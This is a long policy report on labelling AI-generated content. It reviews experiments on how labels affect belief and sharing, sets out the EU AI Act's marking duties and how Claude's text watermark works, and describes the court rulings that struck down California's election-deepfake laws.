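The second experiment suggests that this is because readers assume full automation when the label isn't explained. The "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect when participants were told it meant that AI had polished the style of a journalist's article, or that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. Ratings fell when participants were told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and they fell by about the same amount when participants got no explanation. The photographers who objected to Meta's "Made with AI" label had good reason,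 since many viewers would have taken it to mean that no photographer was involved.

*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest test with images. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the EU and the United States judged 24 posts each. The posts were split equally among four types, which combined an AI-generated or human-made image with a true or false claim. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw a correct label on every AI image, and a third saw a mix of correct and deliberately incorrect labels.

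The labels helped people judge false claims that came with AI images. People who saw labels judged 84.9% of these claims correctly, compared with 82.1% for people who saw none. But they were more likely to reject true claims that came with AI images and to accept false claims that came with human-made ones. The labels didn't affect how people judged true claims with human-made images. Across all posts, people in the two label groups were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

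The true claims with AI images were somewhat artificial. The researchers could not find enough real examples, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. Still, other work has found a similar result. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint on two experiments with 11,044 people, reports that labels on AI images in political news posts lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

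Readers in China may react differently. In a 2024 experiment, 433 people rated Weibo-style posts about food safety and disease (Weibo is a Chinese platform similar to X). A red notice that AI had generated the text lowered the credibility of correct posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.7. One proposed explanation is that people in China tend to regard AI more favourably and see it as objective. The result deserves some caution because the experiment used only eight posts and the rise is far larger than the effects in the Western experiments. If the result is correct, a label meant to protect people from false health advice would make the advice more convincing in some places.

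Koh and Chen favor provenance labels because such labels leave viewers to decide what is true. In these experiments, viewers treated the label as evidence about whether the content was true. That is reasonable when most of the AI images they see are fakes, but it works badly when a platform labels everything made by AI, because most of that content is harmless and some of it illustrates true stories.

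### Why arguments keep their force

One well-designed experiment found that authorship labels made no difference to how persuasive an argument was. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a short argument, written by GPT-4o, for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. Some people read that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and the rest got no information about the author.

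The arguments raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the label made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. In a 2025 preprint of the same study, the change in support differed by 0.11 points between people shown the AI label and people shown no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

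This is consistent with the findings above, mainly because pictures and arguments persuade in different ways. An image of Trump confronting police officers is evidence only if a camera captured the scene, and an "AI-generated" label means that none did. An argument for paying student-athletes gives reasons, which a reader can weigh without knowing who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that the messages stayed persuasive despite the label because they were logical and evidence-based, and that a label might weaken messages built on personal stories more.

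The wording probably helped too. These participants read that the author was an *expert* AI model, whereas Altay and Gilardi's participants mostly pictured a machine working without supervision. Few people have firm views on the topics used, which may also have mattered. The effect sizes may hardly conflict, since Altay and Gilardi found a drop of two or three points and the interval in the policy experiment does not rule out an effect of a point and a half.

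For an overseer, this means an AI label offers little protection against an argument that persuades by leaving out relevant facts, so someone would have to check the facts.

### What happens to posts without a label

The Oversight Board worries that when labelling is patchy, people will trust unlabelled content more because other content carries a label. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect.

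Platforms still leave many deepfakes and AI-generated posts unlabelled. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and experts reviewed 500 of them. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified. (The researchers use "deepfake" for any realistic fake, including those made without AI.) The researchers also uploaded AI content that still carried standard provenance signals, which should be easy to detect, and the platforms labelled 61% of it.

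Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their German experiment to measure how labelling affects unlabelled posts. In the groups that saw labels, only three of the six AI images carried one. People in those groups were slightly more confident that the events in unlabelled images had happened, by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the labels' direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The same effect could explain the extra belief in false claims with human-made images that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found, but they mention another possibility, that labels make people watch for AI and forget about older kinds of deception.

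Altay and Gilardi found no such effect in either of their experiments, but the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In their second experiment, ratings of unlabelled headlines changed by 0.04 on a six-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. The top of that range is equivalent to 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. The German effect is 0.019 on that scale, so they could have missed an effect of that size.

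An effect this small can still matter, because so many false posts go unlabelled. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the German labels lowered belief in each labelled image by 0.091. Suppose that a user sees 100 false posts, that AI made 15 of them (roughly the share in European fact-checkers' articles) and that the platform labels a third of those. Belief falls by 0.091 for each of the five labelled posts, or about 0.46 in total, and rises by 0.019 for each of the other 95, or about 1.8 in total. Overall, the labels make the false posts more believable. Even if the platform labelled all 15, the total rise would still be slightly larger than the total fall. The two would cancel out if it labelled about 17% of all false posts.

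This sum is rough and may be too pessimistic. A quarter of the posts in the German experiment carried labels, and people who see labels less often may read less into their absence. The experiment also contained no misleading human-made images, so applying its estimate to them is an assumption. Some of the extra trust is welcome because it went to real photographs. When Pawelczyk and colleagues looked at real photographs and unlabelled AI images separately, the increase was 0.024 for the photographs and 0.011 for the AI images, and only the first was statistically significant. A user who sees mostly genuine news might therefore benefit overall.

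### The liar's dividend

Labels might also make people doubt real content. The liar's dividend is the gain to someone who dismisses real evidence as AI-made, such as a politician who falsely claims an embarrassing recording is a deepfake. Höltervennhoff and colleagues name it as a danger of generative AI, but their experiment did not measure it. Altay and Gilardi cite earlier research in which people told about deepfakes became more likely to think that any video was fake, even a real one.

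The experiments on AI labels don't show that labels make it easier to deny real evidence, as would happen if they worked like those warnings. Altay and Gilardi expected people who saw AI labels to lose some trust in news and journalists, but in both experiments trust was about the same with labels as without. In the German experiment, real photographs became slightly more believable.

Altay and Gilardi come closest to measuring the liar's dividend. When they put AI labels on headlines that humans had written, perceived accuracy fell by 2.11 percentage points and willingness to share by 3.61. If the same holds for recordings, a politician who got a platform to label a genuine recording as AI-made would gain only a little. A politician's own denial, repeated by supporters, could be far more effective, but none of these experiments tested that.

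Frequent labeling mistakes could make such denials more plausible. In focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held before their survey, many participants said they would lose confidence in the labels if they saw wrong ones. One group worried that false labels on historical photographs could make people question events such as the Holocaust.

### Labels on live platforms

Most of these results come from people who knew they were in a survey. Data from real feeds mainly cover engagement, such as likes and comments. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) analysed engagement on TikTok after the platform began to require disclosure of AI content, and also ran six preregistered experiments. The experiments are a useful check because videos with a disclosure may differ from other videos in many ways. Disclosure reduced engagement, mainly because viewers felt less of a personal connection and thought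 the creator had made less effort. Signs of greater effort reduced the effect.

Researchers in Denmark found the same pattern when they changed only the label on identical content. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that engagement dropped substantially for content labelled as fully AI-generated and less for content labelled as AI-enhanced.

This seems to contradict Wittenberg and colleagues' finding that an AI label barely changed what people said they would do. The kinds of posts may explain the difference. People follow a TikTok creator partly for the person, so they mind if a machine did the work, but they have no such relationship with whoever posted a fake picture of Trump's arrest. If both findings hold, an AI label reduces the audience for harmless creative work and does little to slow the spread of deceptive images, which is roughly the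 opposite of what an overseer would want.

It also gives honest creators a reason to keep quiet about using AI. Meta's rule of December 2026 counters this by reducing the reach of undeclared content, but the label itself may hurt some creators as much as the penalty. *The Disclosure Dilemma* reports an experiment in which 1,500 people read AI-written public health messages. Those who were told about the AI at the start found the messages less credible and retained 17% less of the information. But those who found out afterwards lost trust in the organisation behind the messages, even though they had not suspected AI until then. A health agency has good reason to disclose its use of AI because it will need that trust for its next message, whereas the page that posted the fake video of Haifa had little reputation to lose.

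## The European duty to mark AI output, and Claude's text watermark

Labeling an item "AI-generated" requires knowing that AI made it, and for video Meta relied mostly on uploaders to disclose this. European legislators put the duty on the companies that run the generators. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required those companies to mark what their systems produce, whether or not it could mislead anyone, so the rule is almost purely about provenance. It also covers text, which is much harder to mark than a picture.

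### Three duties

The Act separates providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the EU market under their own name, from deployers, which use one professionally. Three of its duties concern AI-made content, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*:

| Duty | Who has it | What triggers it | Main exemptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-readable mark, Article 50(2) | Provider | AI generates or alters audio, images, video or text | Standard editing, and changes that leave the input substantially the same |
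| Disclosure of deepfakes, Article 50(4) | Deployer | AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic | A lighter form of disclosure for evident art, satire and fiction |
| Disclosure of published text, Article 50(4) | Deployer | AI-made or AI-altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Human review or editorial control, if someone holds editorial responsibility |

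(All three also have an exemption for law enforcement.)

Only the provider's duty depends on origin alone. The two duties on deployers are mixed rules, because they also depend on whether the content could deceive people or concerns a subject of public interest. The deepfake duty would not cover the looped clip of President Biden, just as Meta's 2020 policy did not, because nobody used AI to make it.

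Private individuals are exempt too. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and posts them on social media is not a deployer, unless they regularly earn money that way. Pablo Xavier could therefore post his pictures of the Pope without a label. The page behind the fake video of Haifa could earn money from its viewers, so it would probably count as a deployer, though a European regulator might not be able to reach its owners.

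The duties on deployers have applied in full since August 2. Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to add marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and national authorities handle most enforcement.

### Light editing, human review and code

In guidelines from July 2026, the European Commission (2026) lists the kinds of editing that need no mark, including correcting grammar, translating a text, and slightly cropping a photograph or removing dust spots from it. Meta had put its "Made with AI" label on photographers' pictures for edits of this sort. The guidelines do require a mark for summarising a text, rewriting it in another style or inserting a person into a picture.

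The exemption for published text requires a reviewer who knows the subject to examine the substance, not just the spelling, and someone to be legally responsible for the publication. This follows the Global Partnership group's reasoning that once a person takes responsibility for a text, readers need not be told about the AI. The exemption may be hard to enforce, because a regulator would struggle to show that nobody had read a particular article. Under a voluntary code that accompanies the law, publishers without existing editorial procedures must name the responsible person and describe their review process, but they don't have to record each review.

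Under the guidelines, the marking duty does not cover source code, very short text such as captions, or messages that only machines read. When an AI agent clicks a button on a website, that action needs no mark either, so Article 50(2) is of little use for overseeing what agents do.

The Commission also tries to keep origin out of decisions about harm. A mark or label should not affect whether an authority or a platform considers an item illegal. For example, a deepfake that infringes a trademark is unlawful whether or not it is labelled.

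### The Code of Practice

The law requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but leaves the methods open. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, gives more detail. Companies may sign it to help show that they comply with the law, but signing is not conclusive proof. The law firm Morais Leitão's briefing *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the Commission judged the Code adequate on July 8 and that the board of national AI representatives agreed the next day.

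About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Its later list has 95 signatories to the section on providers and 192 to the section on deployers, and some organisations signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as providers, while the deployers include Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania. Midjourney, whose generator made the pictures of the Pope's coat, is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law, and find their own way to show that they do.

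For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, the Code generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. The requirement starts at 200 tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads and writes), or roughly 150 English words.

Signatories must also supply a way to detect their marks, normally free of charge. A reader who doesn't know which company's model wrote a text would have to try every company's detector. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that signatories must therefore make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027. They could route queries to the right detector, embed a public signpost that names it, or build a shared detector.

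The Code calls for low error rates but sets no maximum, and until common tests exist, signatories will mostly judge themselves by their own benchmarks.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the European rules, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes in its advice on Claude's watermark. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users, and covers images, video and audio but not text. Its main addition is to set rules for platforms and device makers. From 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data that a file carries, which the European Code only encourages them to preserve. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer users the option to record that a device took the picture. The camera rules could help people confirm that a photograph is real, which a mark on AI output can't do.

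### How a text watermark works

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced in August that new models would watermark their text. It described the method in Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The mark adds no hidden characters. It lies in the choice of words, and it works roughly like this:

1. Claude writes one word at a time. (Strictly, one token.) At each step it gives every possible next word a probability. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" are likely, and "sugary" is not.
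2. Without a watermark, an ordinary random number then settles which of the likely words Claude uses.
3. With a watermark, the random number comes from a secret key combined with the few words just before. The same key and the same preceding words always give the same number, but to anyone without the key the numbers look random.
4. A detector that has the key goes through a finished text, works out the numbers again and scores how well each word fits them. A high total suggests that Claude chose many of the words.

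The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed an approach of this kind in 2022. Claude's version is based on SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. SynthID-Text picks each word through a tournament. In its simplest form, the model draws two candidate words from its own probabilities, and the key assigns each a score of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random.

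The key scores each word 1 after some phrases and 0 after others, so across many texts the model uses a word like "overcast" as often as it would without the watermark. But the words that win tournaments score 1 more often than they would by chance.

The more freedom the model has in choosing a word, the more often its two draws differ and the higher the average score. If the draws differ, the chance that at least one scores 1 is three in four, so the winner's average score is 0.75. If they are the same word, that word wins whatever its score, and the average stays at 0.50. If the draws differ a fifth of the time, the average over the whole text is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.55.

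### A worked example

Suppose words score 0.50 on average in ordinary text and 0.55 in marked text. Chance can easily hide a difference this small in a short passage. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the average, is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of words. Suppose also that the detector flags a text only if its average is at least three standard errors above 0.50.

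| Length | Standard error | Marked average, in standard errors above chance | Share of marked texts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 words | 0.035 | 1.4 | about 5% |
| 1,000 words | 0.016 | 3.2 | about 56% |

At either length, the detector would wrongly flag about 13 in every 10,000 unmarked texts. A lower threshold would catch more marked texts but also wrongly flag more unmarked ones.

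Real schemes combine several scores per word, which makes the watermark easier to detect. If each word had ten independent scores with the same lift, 200 words would provide as much evidence as 2,000 words with one score each, and the marked average would be 4.5 standard errors above chance. In practice the gain is smaller, because later rounds of a tournament have fewer different words left to choose between.

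The same arithmetic explains why some kinds of text carry little signal. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right answer is "Mathematica". Both draws produce it, so the word adds no signal. Code is similar because a different term would often break the program, although its comments leave more freedom. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a human text, the mark can exist only in the corrections, and there may be too few of them to detect it.

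Anthropic says the watermark doesn't affect the quality of Claude's writing. It cites its own tests and a Google DeepMind experiment that used a watermarking model for part of the Gemini chatbot's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both companies would like this to be true, but the design makes it plausible, since the key changes only how the model makes choices that would otherwise be random.

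### What a positive result means

A positive result means that Claude probably chose much of the wording. It can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited, and it doesn't identify the user, because the mark contains no information about people or their chats. It also doesn't show that the text is false or that anyone did anything wrong.

People can also misread the statistics. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that a detector measures how unlikely such a score would be if the text had no watermark, not how likely it is that AI wrote the text. The latter also depends on how common AI writing is. Suppose that Claude wrote 100 of 10,000 essays, each 1,000 words long, and people wrote the rest. The detector in the worked example would flag about 56 of Claude's essays and about 13 of the human ones. Roughly one flag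 in five would be wrong, even though the detector would flag only about one human essay in 750. Susser and colleagues worry about a professor who hears that an essay is 68% likely to contain AI text and concludes that the student cheated.

A negative result proves even less, because the text may be short or heavily edited, or may come from another company's model, which has a different key.

Translation is the oddest case. If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and Claude translates it into English, Claude chooses every English word, so the essay carries a full watermark even though every argument is the student's. Before the final guidelines, a summary by the law firm Sidley listed AI translations among the content that providers must mark. The Commission then listed them as exempt, but Anthropic marks them anyway. The exemption still allows marking, and Anthropic builds the watermark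 into the model, so it applies to everything the model writes.

So the exemption protects the provider from a fine but doesn't help the student. Office workers have a milder version of this problem. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own releases could put an AI signature on them. The signature would often be too faint to detect after a light tidy-up, but a translation would carry it in full.

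Anthropic watermarks text for users worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit the mark to one region.

### Signed metadata works the other way round

When Claude creates an image or another supported file, Anthropic attaches a Content Credential, a signed note in the C2PA format. The Code does not mention C2PA, but IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, says that no other technology meets its criteria for signed metadata.

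| | Text watermark | Signed metadata |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it is | In the choice of words | In a note attached to a file |
| What a check gives | A statistical score | Confirmation of who signed the note and that nobody has altered it since |
| After copying and pasting | Usually still there | Gone |
| What it can record | In Claude's case, only that Claude was probably involved | Also the tool, the time and the type of edit |

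Susser and colleagues describe digital signatures and watermarks as functional opposites, because a signature should fail if anyone alters the document, whereas a watermark should survive a fair amount of alteration. Signed metadata is therefore much better evidence when it is present, but its absence means little because files lose it so easily. Missing metadata would become suspicious only if nearly everything had it, including genuine photographs. California's rules for cameras are a step in that direction.

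### Who may use the detector

Anyone can check a file for Claude's credential with a free online tool, but the detector for the text watermark is not public. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview of the detector for organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, universities and EU civil society groups. Some businesses also have access because they need to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

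The Code permits this restriction because text watermarks are less reliable than other marks and could mislead untrained users. Signatories may keep the restriction only until better detectors become standard. Security is another reason for it. Susser and colleagues explain that most current schemes use the same key to make and detect a mark, so anyone who holds the detector could forge marks. Even a detector that people can only query reveals some information about how to evade it.

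These are sensible reasons, but they weaken the case for the law. The Commission says the law is meant to enable people to tell AI content from other content. For now, someone who reads a watermarked article can't check for the watermark unless a journalist or researcher does it for them. Ordinary readers must rely on the disclosure duty in Article 50(4), which doesn't apply if an editor has reviewed the article.

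### Gaps

People can run open-weight models without the marking step, and the Code requires little of those who release such models under open licences. For instance, signatories must normally prohibit users from removing metadata marks, but for open-source systems they need only include a note on good practice in the documentation.

Anthropic says light editing probably won't completely remove the watermark, but replacing every word will. It adds that one could then question whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point when a person rewrites a draft in their own words, but less so when they have another program do it.

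Forgery could do more damage, because it creates evidence against people who have done nothing. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) cites research in which attackers put false marks on genuine human work. A politician could try to discredit a real document this way, a more elaborate form of the liar's dividend.

As with Meta's labels, the mark will mostly identify people who weren't hiding anything.

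### The case for marking

The Commission expects marks to help institutions as well as individual readers. Large platforms have a separate legal duty to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and machine-readable marks let them find and label AI content without waiting for the uploader to disclose it. This would have helped with the Haifa video if its generator had marked it and the mark had survived.

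Marking probably also needs a law. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Watermarking* that marking runs against AI companies' business interests, since customers may avoid a tool that leaves traces. They cite reports that OpenAI decided in 2024 not to watermark ChatGPT's text, partly because people might use it less. A company that marks its output when its competitors don't risks losing customers to them, and a duty on every company removes most of that risk.

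Some supporters of marking stand to gain from it. Companies that sell marking and detection tools may sign the Code, and every new duty enlarges their market. Google invented the watermark that Anthropic has adapted. IPTC promotes metadata standards, so it has an institutional interest in their use. Anthropic makes no grand claims for watermarking and says it is adding the watermark to comply with the law.

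WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence and has no marking product to sell, wanted the rules to go further. Its *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026) proposed requiring providers to record which tools and models someone used on a file, for which operations and in what order, while protecting personal data by default. Such a record could distinguish a photograph with a speck of dust removed from a wholly generated one, which Meta's first label did not do. The final Code only encourages providers to record this. It supplies separate "generated" and "modified" icons for deepfakes and published text, but deployers may choose another label.

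### Origin and truth

Germani and Spitale object that a watermark shows which model produced something, but not whether it is accurate or meant to deceive. They think labels based on watermarks would stigmatise accurate AI-written work, such as a leaflet about vaccines, and make people less wary of unlabelled lies.

They also argue that "AI-generated" makes little sense for work that people and software produce together. Their main example is *Hypnocracy*, a book by the Italian author Andrea Colamedici, published under the name of an invented philosopher. Colamedici later explained that he had mixed passages from ChatGPT and Claude with his own and edited everything together, and that nobody could now say who wrote what. Germani and Spitale would prefer a short statement of how an author used AI and who checked the result. (They used AI to help draft their own paper, and say so.)

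Much of this criticism concerns visible labels, which Article 50(2) doesn't require. The exemption for text that a responsible editor has reviewed also partly answers it. But the watermark stays in the text after review, and a university with access to the detector could still treat the watermark as proof of who wrote an essay.

They go too far when they say that knowing an item is synthetic is no help in judging its accuracy. That holds for arguments, but not for realistic pictures that people take as evidence of an event. The watermark score in the worked example is also more gradual than the nearly all-or-nothing signal they describe. If Claude supplied half the words of a 1,000-word text, the average would be 0.525, or 1.6 standard errors above chance. The result becomes all-or-nothing only when a threshold is applied. A middling score could come from a text that Claude half wrote, or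 from one it wrote entirely that happened to score low, so the score is a poor measure of how much a person contributed.

Their alternative depends on people stating honestly how they worked. An author like Colamedici may eventually do so, but someone running a fake news page won't. Germani and Spitale accept that such statements can't cover billions of items, and they support watermarks for spotting bots, spam and other fully automated output, where nobody loses credit for work they did.

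### Measuring the whole instead of judging the item

Susser and colleagues agree that watermarks are poor evidence about a single text, but think they could be good evidence about a large collection. They compare this to wastewater testing, which shows health officials how far a disease has spread in a town without testing any one person. A university could use watermarks to estimate how much of its students' work comes from AI, and then change how it sets and marks assignments instead of accusing individuals.

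Estimating how many texts Claude wrote is much easier than identifying which ones. In the worked example, a university has 10,000 essays of 200 words each, and Claude wrote 1,000 of them. If the detector checked each essay separately, it would flag about 50 of those 1,000 and about 11 of the other 9,000. But the average score over all two million words would be 0.505, which is 14 standard errors above chance. From that average, the university could estimate Claude's share at 10%, give or take about 1.5 percentage points, without identifying any students.

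Students who face no punishment also have little reason to disguise their essays, so this kind of measurement prompts less evasion than a system of accusations would. A few evaders hardly change the total. A music streaming service could use the same method to measure how much of each genre is synthetic, and a scientific archive could track AI use across fields.

The estimate depends on knowing how strong the mark is. Susser and colleagues note that watermarks need less outside calibration than wastewater tests, because the same company inserts and detects the mark. This holds for unmarked text, which averages 0.50 by design. But if students rework Claude's sentences until the lift falls from 0.05 to 0.025, the university will report 5% instead of 10%. It will also miss text from other companies' models unless it can use their detectors.

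Susser and colleagues also acknowledge that the best samples belong to platforms, which may not want to know the answer or publish it. They add that because watermarks are cheap and barely noticeable, legislators may adopt them as a quick fix and put off deciding what to do about the content itself. A census of this kind would show how much of a platform's text came from marked models. To measure how much of the harm came from those models, someone would still have to judge which items were harmful and run the detectors on them, and the people behind the worst items are the most likely to have avoided the mark.

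## California's laws on election deepfakes

The European marking duty applies to AI output whether or not it could hurt anyone. In 2024 California's legislators tried a narrower approach for elections, passing two laws aimed at fakes likely to damage a candidate or voters' confidence in a result. A federal judge ruled against both laws in August 2025.

### The Harris video and the two laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Vice President Kamala Harris. An AI imitation of her voice called her "a deep state puppet" and boasted of hiding her incompetence. Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk reposted the video on X, where it gained more than 100 million views, according to the *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) by Alliance Defending Freedom,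 a conservative legal organisation that represents several of the laws' opponents. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the video should be illegal, and on September 17 he signed two bills.

| | AB 2655 | AB 2839 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the duty | Platforms with at least a million users in California | People who distribute election material, with lighter rules for candidates and broadcasters |
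| What they must do | Let users report fakes, reply within 36 hours, and remove or label covered fakes within 72 hours | Not distribute covered fakes |
| Who can sue | Candidates and officials who have filed a report, and government lawyers | The government and anyone who receives the fake |
| What they can get | A court order | A court order, and for recipients also damages and legal fees |
| Satire and parody | Exempt | Allowed only with a disclaimer |

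Both laws cover "materially deceptive content" and define it in nearly the same words. AB 2839's test has three main parts:

- **Digital origin.** Someone must have "intentionally digitally created or modified" the audio or visual media.
- **False appearance.** The result "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record".
- **Likely harm.** It must be reasonably likely that the content will damage a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, or wrongly make people doubt an election result.

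This is a mixed rule, although its first part covers more than AI. AB 2839 covered slowed-down videos like the one of Nancy Pelosi because they are digitally modified, so it avoided the gap that the Oversight Board criticised in Meta's 2020 policy. It still left out written lies and genuine footage with a false caption.

California had little time to enforce the laws. Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. AB 2655 was not due to start until January 2025. AB 2839 took effect at once, but the judge suspended it on October 2. Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer, says AB 2839 had already stopped her from reposting the Harris video and from posting AI images of Donald Trump running from the police.

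### AB 2655 and platform immunity

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It also preempts, or overrides, state laws that conflict with it. On August 5, 2025, Judge John Mendez announced from the bench that Section 230 preempts AB 2655. He relied on preemption alone and left the free-speech arguments aside, according to Courthouse News.

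Federal courts in California ask in these cases whether the defendant runs an interactive online service, whether somebody else supplied the content, and whether the duty at issue arises from the defendant's conduct as a publisher. The first two questions were easy to answer because the potential defendants were X and the video platform Rumble. On the third, Mendez reasoned that publishers decide whether to take down posts, that adding a label resembles editing, and that the reporting tool existed to serve the removal and labeling duties.

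This objection doesn't depend on whether a law targets AI or harm. A state law that made platforms label every AI image would probably face it, and so would one that made them remove every lie about a candidate. California's separate requirement that large platforms show provenance data starting in 2027 might also be challenged, though displaying information already in a file is less like editing the file.

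Mendez also thought platforms could hardly comply. They would have to know whether the person shown was a candidate, when the election was, and whether the person had really said the words. At least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections, and the law's undefined term "elected official" might cover several hundred thousand people nationwide. A watermark could sometimes show that a clip was synthetic, but a reviewer would still have to judge its effect on an election. Rumble's users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, and its reviewers work by hand.

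The law also gave platforms a reason to remove too much. A candidate could sue over a post that stayed up, but AB 2655 gave nobody a right to sue over a post wrongly taken down. Suppose that a lawsuit costs a platform $50,000 to defend and that removing a harmless post costs it $50 in goodwill. Leaving a reported post up is then the cheaper choice only if the chance of a lawsuit is below one in a thousand. (The figures are invented. In the law's favour, it allowed no damages, and a platform broke the removal rule only if it knew that a post qualified or recklessly disregarded the fact.)

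### AB 2839 and the First Amendment

Mendez's later ruling is more useful to anyone writing a rule about AI content because it addresses the definition itself. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, dated August 29, 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, he found that AB 2839 restricted speech based on its content. American courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, so the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Both sides accepted that test.

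AB 2839 applied to speech about particular topics, such as candidates and ballots. It also favoured some speakers, since candidates could post fakes of themselves if they added a disclaimer. And it discriminated by viewpoint, because it penalised fakes that harmed a candidate but not flattering ones.

The viewpoint problem came from the harm test. A fake that makes a candidate look heroic can deceive voters just as easily as one that makes her look corrupt. California could perhaps have replied that in a two-way race anything that helps one candidate hurts the other, but then the harm test would exclude very little. A pure provenance rule, such as a duty to label every digital fake of a politician, would not have this defect, but it would still force people to add words to their own speech, which also triggers strict scrutiny.

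The state compared its law to defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment has long allowed governments to punish. Mendez disagreed, because fraud requires that someone relied on the lie or suffered an injury, while AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely. The law also let almost anyone sue. A stranger who received a fake could claim damages, even from a person who had reposted it.

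He did accept that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited expert evidence that they can change how people vote and whether they vote. However, in the parallel case on AB 2655, the opponents' expert reported that studies comparing deepfakes with false text find small or statistically insignificant effects, and the state's own expert conceded that research on the effects is limited.

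California lost because it had not shown that milder measures would fail. The District Court suggested several:

- The state could punish only false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation.
- It could punish checkable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote.
- It could let only candidates whom the speech had actually harmed bring a case.
- It could pay for public education about AI, and encourage fact-checking and replies.

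The first three proposals are consequence rules that would apply whether or not AI made the content. The fourth is less convincing. California's expert had warned that fakes spread too fast for governments to counter, and Mendez answered with evidence that X's Community Notes and its chatbot Grok were already labelling misinformation at scale. Wide use of these tools doesn't show that they reach people in time. Meta's fact-checkers, for example, never got to the fake Haifa video. But the state had the burden of proof.

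### The label on satire

California argued that the definition did not cover Kohls's parodies, because nobody would mistake a parody for an authentic record. Earlier in the case, it had argued that a voter who saw the Harris video could have thought it was real. Mendez concluded that the definition covered some satire, since a good imitation of someone's voice is meant to sound like that person.

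AB 2839 let satirists publish if they added a notice that the media had been "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The required lettering was also so large that it would have filled the screen on many videos.

A small notice might not have the same effect as a large one. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* mentions that YouTube shows the Harris video with the words "altered or synthetic content". The state asked Mendez to strike only the size requirement and keep the rest of the satire provision. He refused because, if that provision survived alone, comedians would have to label their work but people who made fakes to deceive voters would not.

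### A harm test that nobody could apply

Mendez also found the law too vague. The Fourteenth Amendment requires laws to make clear what they forbid, and he thought a standard based on harm to "electoral prospects" could not do that. He gave the example of an AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It may please the candidate's base and repel other voters, so whether it helps or hurts the candidate depends on who sees it. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris video, which had started the dispute.

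Courts can apply harm tests. In a defamation case, a judge looks at a particular statement about a particular person, after publication and with evidence. AB 2839 required speakers to predict, before posting, how an electorate would react, and it set no threshold for how much harm counted. Campaign professionals often get such predictions wrong. A rule against giving voters a false polling date also concerns harm to an election, but the person posting can look up the date.

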